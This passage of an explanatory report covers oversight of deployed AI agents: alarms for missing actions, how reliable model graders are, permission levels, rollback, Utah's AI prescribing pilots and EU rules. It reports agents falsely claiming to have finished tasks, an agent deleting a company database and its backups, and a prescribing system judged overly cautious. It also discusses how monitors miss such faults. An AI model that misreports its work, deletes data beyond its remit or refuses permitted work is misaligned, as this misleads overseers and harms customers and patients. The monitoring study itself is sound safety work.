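A company may also learn of real outcomes late or never. It may find a wrong refund in its accounts but never notice a wrong refusal, because the customer may just shop elsewhere. Participants in NIST's workshops expected pop-up surveys to be answered mainly by unhappy people, according to Rao and colleagues. If they are right, such surveys would overstate the error rate but might still reveal a change in it.

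### Actions that stop happening

A company can set an alarm for missing actions without knowing the correct answers, as long as it has a record of how often those actions normally happen. If the actions occur independently at a steady average rate λ, the chance of a gap longer than t is e^(−λt), which falls to one in 1,000 when t is about seven times the average gap.

Suppose the agent pays 50 refunds in a ten-hour day, or one every 12 minutes on average. If the shop raises an alarm after 83 minutes without a refund, about seven times the average gap, it can expect a false alarm about every 20 days. If the agent refers a suspected fraud to staff only once every three days, the same rule would raise an alarm only after three weeks without a referral. The shop would also have to allow for quiet hours and holidays.

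The Boston hospital's broken reminder for lead tests should have appeared about 208 times a day, so an alarm like this would probably have caught the fault on the first day. The fault went undetected for more than two years. The alarm would not have caught the faulty amiodarone alert, which became less frequent over several years but never stopped. To catch a slow decline, the hospital would have had to compare monthly totals or use a CUSUM on the counts.

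A company can apply a similar check to each run. Dubey's simplest test checks only whether the agent's last step was empty or an unfinished tool call. It caught all seven runs that stopped without an answer, which the statistical monitors had missed.

### How reliable is a second model as a grader?

A second model can read all 500 of a day's cases, while a person may have time for only five. Published results on how accurately models judge agents' runs vary widely. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate mobile phones, a model graded runs against a list of specific criteria. It agreed with people on 97% of verdicts about whether the task had succeeded, though only one person checked each of the 100 runs. On a different set of runs, Dubey found that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs.

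This is partly because large differences are easier to judge. Bodhwani and colleagues had several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, grade 25 versions of agents. The main grader saw the tool calls and the customer's goal, and its ranking closely matched the true success rates, with a correlation of 0.94. It preferred the worse of two agents less than 1% of the time when their success rates were more than ten percentage points apart, but 31% of the time when they were closer. A comparison of average grades could therefore easily miss a drop in an agent's success rate from 95% to 90%. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) similarly warns that misjudging 10% to 15% of runs can change the ranking of agents substantially.

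#### What the grader sees

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) showed how much grading depends on the evidence the grader has. The experiment used 100 correct runs from a simulated refund desk and 300 copies of them, each with one planted fault. In some copies, the agent paid a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, then sent the same reply as in the correct run.

A small model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged. It flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the kind of fault, but it flagged the correct originals at exactly the same rate. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. However, it then flagged only 18% of replies that contained an invented promise.

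The faults were artificial, and the graders were much weaker than today's best models, which might do better on the invented promises. But no model could do better on the unchanged replies without more information, because the faulty and correct versions were identical.

A grader can also have all the evidence and misread it. Advani tested five older models as graders on conversations in which an agent falsely claimed to have finished. The best reached an AUROC of 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. Giving the graders the full task specification did not help. They tended to accept a confident closing message as proof that the agent had finished. A simple program trained on the words in labelled conversations reached about 0.83.

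Advani also reports that the program found 72% of the false claims when it flagged a tenth of the conversations, while the best grader found 13%. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the two were tested on different mixes of conversations. The precision figures imply that about 7% of the program's conversations contained false claims, compared with about 45% of the grader's. Even a perfect grader that flagged a tenth of its conversations could have found only about 22% of the false claims. The program's advantage also shrank in unfamiliar work. When it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, it scored at most 0.70, and it needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each type to recover.

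Other weaknesses arise specifically when grading agents. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists a preference for longer runs and a failure to notice when an agent calls a nonexistent tool or gives a tool the wrong values. *TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose models struggled to tell faulty runs from normal ones, while a detector trained for the purpose did better.

#### Can a poor grader still detect drift?

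A grader that misses nearly half of all failures can still be useful because it can read many more cases than a human reviewer. At the error rates Dubey measured for Gemini, it would flag 7.7% of cases when the refund agent is right 95% of the time, and 10.2% when the agent is right 90% of the time. By the audit formula, detecting that difference requires about 780 cases. The grader would read them in less than two days, while the human reviewer needs 30 days to audit 150.

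This calculation assumes that the new failures are as easy to catch as the old ones. Dubey's grader caught every run in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which the agent had received corrupted information. If all the new failures came from corrupted information, the flag rate would rise only from 7.7% to 8.3%, and the shop would need about 11,000 cases, or 22 days, to detect the rise. A tiny change in how the grader judges cases would raise the flag rate as much, and a supplier can update the grader as well as the agent. If the grader relied on the same wrong delivery date as the agent, the new errors would look like correct decisions and the flag rate would not rise.

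The shop therefore has to check the grader too. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend comparing it with known outcomes whenever the company changes the model, instructions or tools, instead of on a fixed schedule. That makes sense for changes the company knows about, but it also needs some regular audits to catch the others. At five audits a day, the human reviewer would find only seven or eight of the agent's errors in a normal month, too few to estimate what share the grader catches. The shop could get hundreds of examples in an afternoon by planting faults in copies of correct cases, as Mohammadi did, but they would include only the kinds of fault that somebody had thought of.

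## When should an agent's freedom to act be widened or withdrawn?

Suppose the online shop's audits show that its agent has started to refuse too many refunds, and somebody has to decide whether it may keep refusing them on its own. This is hard to decide mid-problem, because the manager who wanted the agent will ask for patience, and the clerks who used to do the work may have moved to other jobs. The shop can avoid much of the argument by defining levels of permission in advance.

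| Level | What the agent does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests a decision | Decide every case |
| 2 | Prepares the refund or refusal | Approve each one before it goes out |
| 3 | Acts by itself | Review every case the next day |
| 4 | Acts by itself | Review a random sample |

It makes sense to set a level for each kind of action instead of one for the whole agent. The shop's agent got 98% of domestic requests right but only 70% of foreign ones, so it might be at level 4 for small domestic refunds and level 2 for foreign orders.

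Levels deal mainly with brittleness. Other measures deal with other causes of failure.

| Measure | Cause it addresses | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate levels for each kind of action | Brittleness | Epic's sepsis model in unfamiliar hospitals |
| Triggers for moving down | Drift | Thyroid rules whose error rate rose from 4% to 14% |
| Permission that lapses | Failures that nobody looks for | The lead-test reminder that stopped for 850 days |
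| Ways to undo actions | No person between decision and action | The deleted PocketOS database |
| A named owner | Lost staff and warnings that reach nobody | Hospital users who knew of faults when developers did not |
| Practised manual work | Loss of skill, or a sudden loss of the agent | Bainbridge's control-room operators |

### Moving up and moving down

A clean record supports widening an agent's freedom only if it is long enough. If staff find no serious errors in n randomly chosen cases, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/n. This limit is about 3% after 100 clean cases and 0.6% after 500. To bring it down to one in 1,000, staff would need about 3,000 clean cases.

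The acceptable error rate depends on what an error costs. An error rate of 0.6% costs an average of 24p per case if each error loses £40, but £24 if each loses £4,000. The same 500 cases might justify level 4 for kettles and level 2 for expensive furniture. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise errors and that future cases resemble past ones, so it does not protect against drift.

Lowering the agent's level should usually take less evidence than raising it. If the shop lowers the level by mistake, staff do some unnecessary reviews, but if it waits for proof, customers keep getting wrong answers. The shop could also lower the level by one, without any statistics, whenever it changes the model, the returns policy or the order database, and whenever staff miss their audits. At 500 cases a day and two minutes per review, a day at level 3 after each change would take about 17 hours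 of work.

Staff can also withdraw the agent's freedom in a single case. The Utah Department of Commerce describes one of the state's trials of automatic prescription renewal, in which a request goes straight to a clinician if there are signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. This safeguard only helps with dangers that someone has listed in advance.

### Owners and expiry dates

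Each agent needs an owner who acts on triggers, and that owner should be able to lower the agent's level of autonomy without asking the manager who sponsored it. Clerks and customers can then also take their complaints to the owner.

One reason to let an agent's permission lapse unless somebody renews it is that owners leave, as the developers of expert systems did. If the shop requires the current owner to sign every six months and that person has left, the permission runs out and somebody has to find a successor. Renewal is also a good time to read the recent audits and delete instructions whose purpose nobody remembers. But if renewing takes only a click, owners may start approving without reading, as programmers often do with permission requests.

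Expiry can cause silent failures too, as when hospital staff in Oregon forgot to switch a flu-vaccine alert back on. An expired permission should therefore move the agent down a level and send its cases to a clerk, who will notice the extra work, rather than just stop the agent from answering.

### Undoing actions and doing the work by hand

Restoring last week's instructions is fairly easy if the shop has kept them, but that doesn't reverse the decisions the agent made in the meantime. To find those, the shop needs a record of which model, instructions and data the agent used in each case. It could then rerun every refusal since the database change and pay the customers who were wrongly refused. Money paid out by mistake is harder to recover. The shop could hold large refunds for a day before sending them, or limit the total the agent can pay in a day. Backups only help if the agent can't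 delete them, and the agent at PocketOS was able to.

A rollback can also fail because the old version no longer works. The supplier may have retired the model, or the old instructions may contain last year's returns policy.

If neither version is safe, people have to do the work. At ten minutes a case, 500 cases a day take 83 hours, which is work for about 11 clerks. A shop that has kept only two clerks can't go back to level 1, even if its written plan allows it. It could plan for a partial retreat, in which the clerks decide the most expensive cases and other customers wait.

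Clerks also need practice to keep their skill. The shop could have them decide 25 cases a day before they see the agent's answers, which would take about four hours. The same cases can serve as the random audit, so practice need not take extra time.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has put several of these measures into contracts with companies that want to use AI in medicine. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) instead describes a middle stage of 500 patients, which would end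 at the 600th.

The stages roughly correspond to levels 2, 3 and 4. Nolla's system can choose only from a fixed set of treatments for the skin. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, so even at the last stage its freedom is narrow.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lapses after 12 months. Under the contract, Nolla is fully responsible for monitoring and maintenance and may not disclaim liability for physical harm in its terms of service, so it has a financial reason to look for errors. All parties must consent in writing to any change to the agreed procedures.

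#### What happened in the earlier pilot

Nolla's pilot is too new to have produced results, but in October 2025 Utah signed a similar agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), physicians check renewals before issue for the first 250 patients and after issue for the next 1,000. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

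Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The system referred the other 28% to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, physicians therefore disagreed with about 65 renewal recommendations and considered about 87 referrals overly cautious.

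A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned and agreed with the system on about two-thirds of them, which raised the agreement rate to 97%. But no one rechecked the renewals that the first physician had accepted, so the second review could not have lowered the rate. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, although Utah has also started an independent review.

The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often its system agrees with physicians, among other things, but sets no score that the system must reach to advance a stage or that would send it back one. The state can ask for fuller reports and a plan to correct problems, and either side can end the agreement at any time. The state would probably hesitate to close the programme over a modest rise in errors, so it would help to have agreed on a smaller step, such as a month in which the system needs approval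 before it acts.

Doctronic's founders also said they could tune the system to approve more requests, since physicians had found it too cautious. This would widen its freedom without moving it to a new stage. The earlier reviews would not show how well it handles the newly approved cases, so physicians should again check those in advance.

It is unclear how many cases physicians will review in the second stage. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of them, but the agreement requires physicians to review them all. If physicians reviewed 1,000 patients and found no serious errors, they could rule out a serious error rate above 0.3%. If they reviewed only 100, they could rule out only a rate above 3%.

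#### Would weekly samples catch later drift?

Suppose Nolla's system performs well for 500 patients and then gets worse. Perhaps a new phone camera makes inflamed skin look paler, or new research changes which treatment is best. Nolla has not changed the agreed procedures, so nobody has to ask for consent.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. If the system wrote 100 prescriptions a week and the share that a physician would dispute rose from 4% to 10%, detecting the increase would take about 92 reviews by the standards used in the shop's audits.

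| Prescriptions reviewed each week | Time to detect the rise | Extra disputed prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | Under a week | 6 |
| 10 | 9 weeks | 55 |
| 5 | 18 weeks | 110 |

The weekly volume and sample sizes are invented, but at any volume, a physician who reviews a tenth of the cases needs ten times as long to see the same amount of evidence. A sudden, large failure would still show quickly. If physicians disputed 40% of prescriptions, the first week's sample of ten would contain about four disputed ones.

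As with the shop's foreign orders, problems in a small group of patients could last much longer unless physicians reviewed extra cases from that group. Reviewers would also miss some drift, because a physician who sees only the misleading photograph may agree with the wrong prescription.

The scheme would therefore catch severe drift after the 500th patient, but could easily miss moderate drift for months of a one-year pilot. Nolla could improve it with little extra work by returning to full review for 100 patients whenever the model changes, and by asking patients some weeks later whether their skin has improved.

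The physicians' independence matters too. Nolla's chief medical adviser belongs to the team that oversees its pilot. Utah announced outside evaluators when it launched its new medical pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Outside reviewers can still depend on the company they review. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it made no redactions.

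### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act divides monitoring between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. For "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing people's credit, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions for monitoring and give competent people authority to oversee the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

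Most of these duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, with a further deadline in August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), also gives 2028 as the year of full effect. The requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect on 2 August 2026.

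A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop could leave it unmonitored without breaking these rules. But if the shop adapted the agent to screen job applicants, it could take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that this happens when a company adapts a purchased system for a high-risk use.

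In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency took a broader approach in their guidance to US banks on model risk. They advised banks to keep a list of all their models, compare predictions with outcomes, have people independent of a model's developers challenge it, and review each model at least once a year. The yearly review resembles a permission that lapses, except that a bank could keep using a model when its review was overdue. The regulators wrote the guidance for models that produce estimates, so it gave little help with software that also acts.

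Since a 2022 change in US law, manufacturers seeking Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a medical device have been able to submit a plan for later changes to it. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on devices that use AI recommends that the plan describe the changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

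A company could use the same idea for an agent, for example by agreeing in advance that a new model can replace the old one if it passes the stored tests and staff then review its first 500 cases. But such a plan covers only changes the company intends to make, so it would not help if the supplier updated the model without notice or customers began to send different requests.

It is unclear whether the FDA's rules apply to Nolla. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, the law professor Sara Gerke pointed out that Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

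### Is the oversight worth its cost?

The cost of these measures can exceed the value of a small agent. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. An agent that saves ten hours a week at €30 an hour saves €15,600 a year, so recovering that cost would take between 18 months and just over two and a half years, and the supplier might well retire the model before then. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that postponing them only delayed the problem.

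For a single kind of action, a company can estimate whether review is worthwhile. Let c be the cost of reviewing one case, p the chance that the agent is wrong, q the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and h the harm it would cause. Review before the action pays for itself if

c < p × q × h

A clerk's two-minute review of a case might cost £1. If the agent is wrong in 5% of cases and the clerk catches half the errors, review saves money when an error costs more than £40. If the agent is wrong in only 1% of cases, an error must cost more than £200 for review to save money.

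Review is worth less when the reviewer is inattentive. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. By the formula, if a reviewer caught errors at that rate and the agent was wrong 5% of the time, an error would have to cost about £147 before review was worthwhile. When errors are rare, reviewers have little to find and tend to stop looking, so both p and q fall as the agent improves. At that point the shop would do better to stop approving every small refund and spend the time on large ones and random audits. It would still need the audits to detect any new rise in p.

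Oversight also causes delay. Doctronic was still in its first stage after seven months, although the agreement was for only 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit, because most measures of benefit belonged to later stages. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, says failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. He has an obvious interest in faster renewals, but if he is even partly right, slow stages harm patients too.

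In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called for an immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which it said it had learned of only after the system was in use. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) defended its agreements as controlled tests of safety and governance, and the state later formed a working group with the board. If the two bodies had agreed beforehand on what results would justify a suspension, they could have argued about the evidence instead of whether the state had moved too quickly.

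Whether oversight removes the benefit of autonomy depends on how long it takes to check a case compared with deciding it. Deciding all 500 of the shop's daily cases by hand takes 83 hours, approving the agent's decisions takes 17, and auditing 25 cases takes four. The shop therefore gets most of the labour saving even if a clerk approves every decision, but a customer who writes at midnight has to wait until morning for an answer. In medicine, checking properly may take almost as long as deciding, because the physician has to read the same history, so an agent that needs approval in advance saves much less time.
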